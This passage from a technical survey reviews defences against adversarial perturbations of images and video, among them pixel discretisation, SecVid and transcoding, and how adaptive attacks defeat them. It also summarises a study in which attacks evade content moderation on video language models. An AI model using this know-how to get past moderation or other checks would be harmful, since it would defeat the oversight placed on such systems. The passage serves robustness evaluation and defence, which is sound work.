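Saving to disk destroys some attacks, and defenders have tried to get the same effect deliberately. The simplest defense is to check that pixel values are whole numbers, which Bonnet and colleagues said would block most published attacks. An attacker can pass this check by rounding, and saving to an 8-bit file rounds the values anyway, so the check adds nothing for a service that accepts only such files. It could help a program that accepts arrays directly, but it has to run before resizing, which gives ordinary frames fractional values too.

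A stronger version rounds more coarsely. With 8 allowed values per colour instead of 256, neighbouring values are about 36 levels apart, and most small changes disappear. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested this against an attacker who knows about the rounding in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. Rounding has no usable gradient, so the attack uses the real rounding to compute the classifier's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The table shows results for classifiers without adversarial training. The attacker's limit was about 77 levels on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 2 levels on CIFAR-10 and 1 level on ImageNet.

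| Images | Allowed values per colour | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 | 99.2% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet | 256 | 94.5% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 88.1% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 50.8% | 24.4% |

The method works on digits because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. With two allowed values, the border lies halfway between them, and a change of 77 levels can't push a black pixel across it. Photographs contain pixels of every shade, so some always lie next to a border. A change of 2 levels pushes those pixels across, and each one jumps by 36 levels. Using more allowed values makes the jumps smaller but puts more pixels near a border, while using fewer removes detail that the classifier needs. Chen and colleagues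 also chose the allowed colours to suit the images, but with 300 colours, accuracy under attack on ImageNet rose only from 27.5% to 34.8%.

*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes SecVid, a defence designed for video. A neural network converts each frame into a representation made up mostly of zeros and near-zeros. SecVid then replaces the values with the nearest entries from a list of 1,024, which plays a role similar to a codec's quantisation. A second network rebuilds the frame for the classifier.

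Song and colleagues tested SecVid on 3,911 adversarial clips, using two action classifiers, C3D and I3D, and two collections of short clips. They included only clips that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so the share SecVid corrected is a destruction rate. This rate ranged from 79% to 100%, depending on the attack, classifier and collection. DiffPure, a much slower defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, corrected 54% to 71%.

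SecVid lowered accuracy on ordinary clips by 2 to 5 percentage points, for example from 78.3% to 73.7% for C3D on UCF-101. Processing took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long. In a test of three attacks, raising ε from 8 to 64 levels made little difference to how many clips SecVid corrected. For one attack, it corrected 92.3% at both values. Larger perturbations usually survive compression better, so this result is surprising. It suggests that these attacks depended on patterns that SecVid removes however strong they are.

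All the main attacks were black-box, computed without the classifier's gradient. Song and colleagues expect SecVid to handle white-box attacks equally well, but they didn't run any, because the ones they considered had no public code. To test an attack aimed at SecVid itself, they used square patches of random noise covering 5% of each frame, and SecVid corrected 72% to 89% of those clips. Random noise doesn't exploit knowledge of the defence, so a stronger test would pass the gradient through both of SecVid's networks and approximate the step between them, much as Chen and colleagues did for rounding. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary codec such as H.264, so we can't tell how many of the 3,911 clips would have failed just from being saved as normal video files.

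The usual rule is that designers must test any such defence against attackers who know about it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this rule to defences that hide or randomise the gradient. The attack approximates the true gradient when it is unavailable and uses its average when it is random. The rule also applies to a platform that relies on its own transcoding for protection. Attackers can upload test clips, download the results and estimate the transcoding settings, so the platform can't assume those settings will stay secret.

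Removing perturbations also does little against attacks that don't use them. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on five video language models, using attacks that evade content moderation without relying on small pixel changes. In most combinations, the defences corrected fewer than 10% of the model's mistakes, and often none. The choice of model explained about eight times as much of the variation as the choice of defence.

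One of the eleven defences, VideoPure, was built for video and relies on smooth motion between neighbouring frames, but it did no better than the image defences. It received only 32 frames from the whole video. These could be seconds apart, so the smooth motion was missing. The same problem could weaken it against ordinary perturbations if it runs after frame sampling, though the experiment didn't test that.

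### When the perturbation is meant to protect the video

Losing the perturbation in storage helps defenders against an attack, but it hurts people who perturb their own videos to keep models from using them, as Liu and colleagues proposed doing. The publisher chooses the perturbation once, before the platform chooses the codec settings and whoever collects the video chooses the decoder, frame rate, resizing method and model. The collector can also compress the clip again to remove the protection.

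In the invented example, 20 of the 100 clips still fool the classifier after transcoding. That might be enough for an attacker, but someone who wanted to protect all 100 would find 80 of them readable. Checking only the first lossy file would have overstated the protection, because 41 clips were still unreadable then.

Platforms often store several versions of a video at different resolutions, and a collector needs only one that a model can read. If the protection holds for 80% of clips in each of three versions, and failures are independent, then all three versions are protected for only 51% of clips (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Failures will probably overlap, which raises that figure, but not above 80%.

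People protecting a video can improve their chances by optimising the perturbation over several resolutions and codec settings, as some attackers do, and by accepting a more visible change. They should also download every version the platform offers and test each on more than one model. A good result holds only for the settings and models tested. If the platform later changes its encoder, they can upload a new version but can't repair copies that others have already downloaded.
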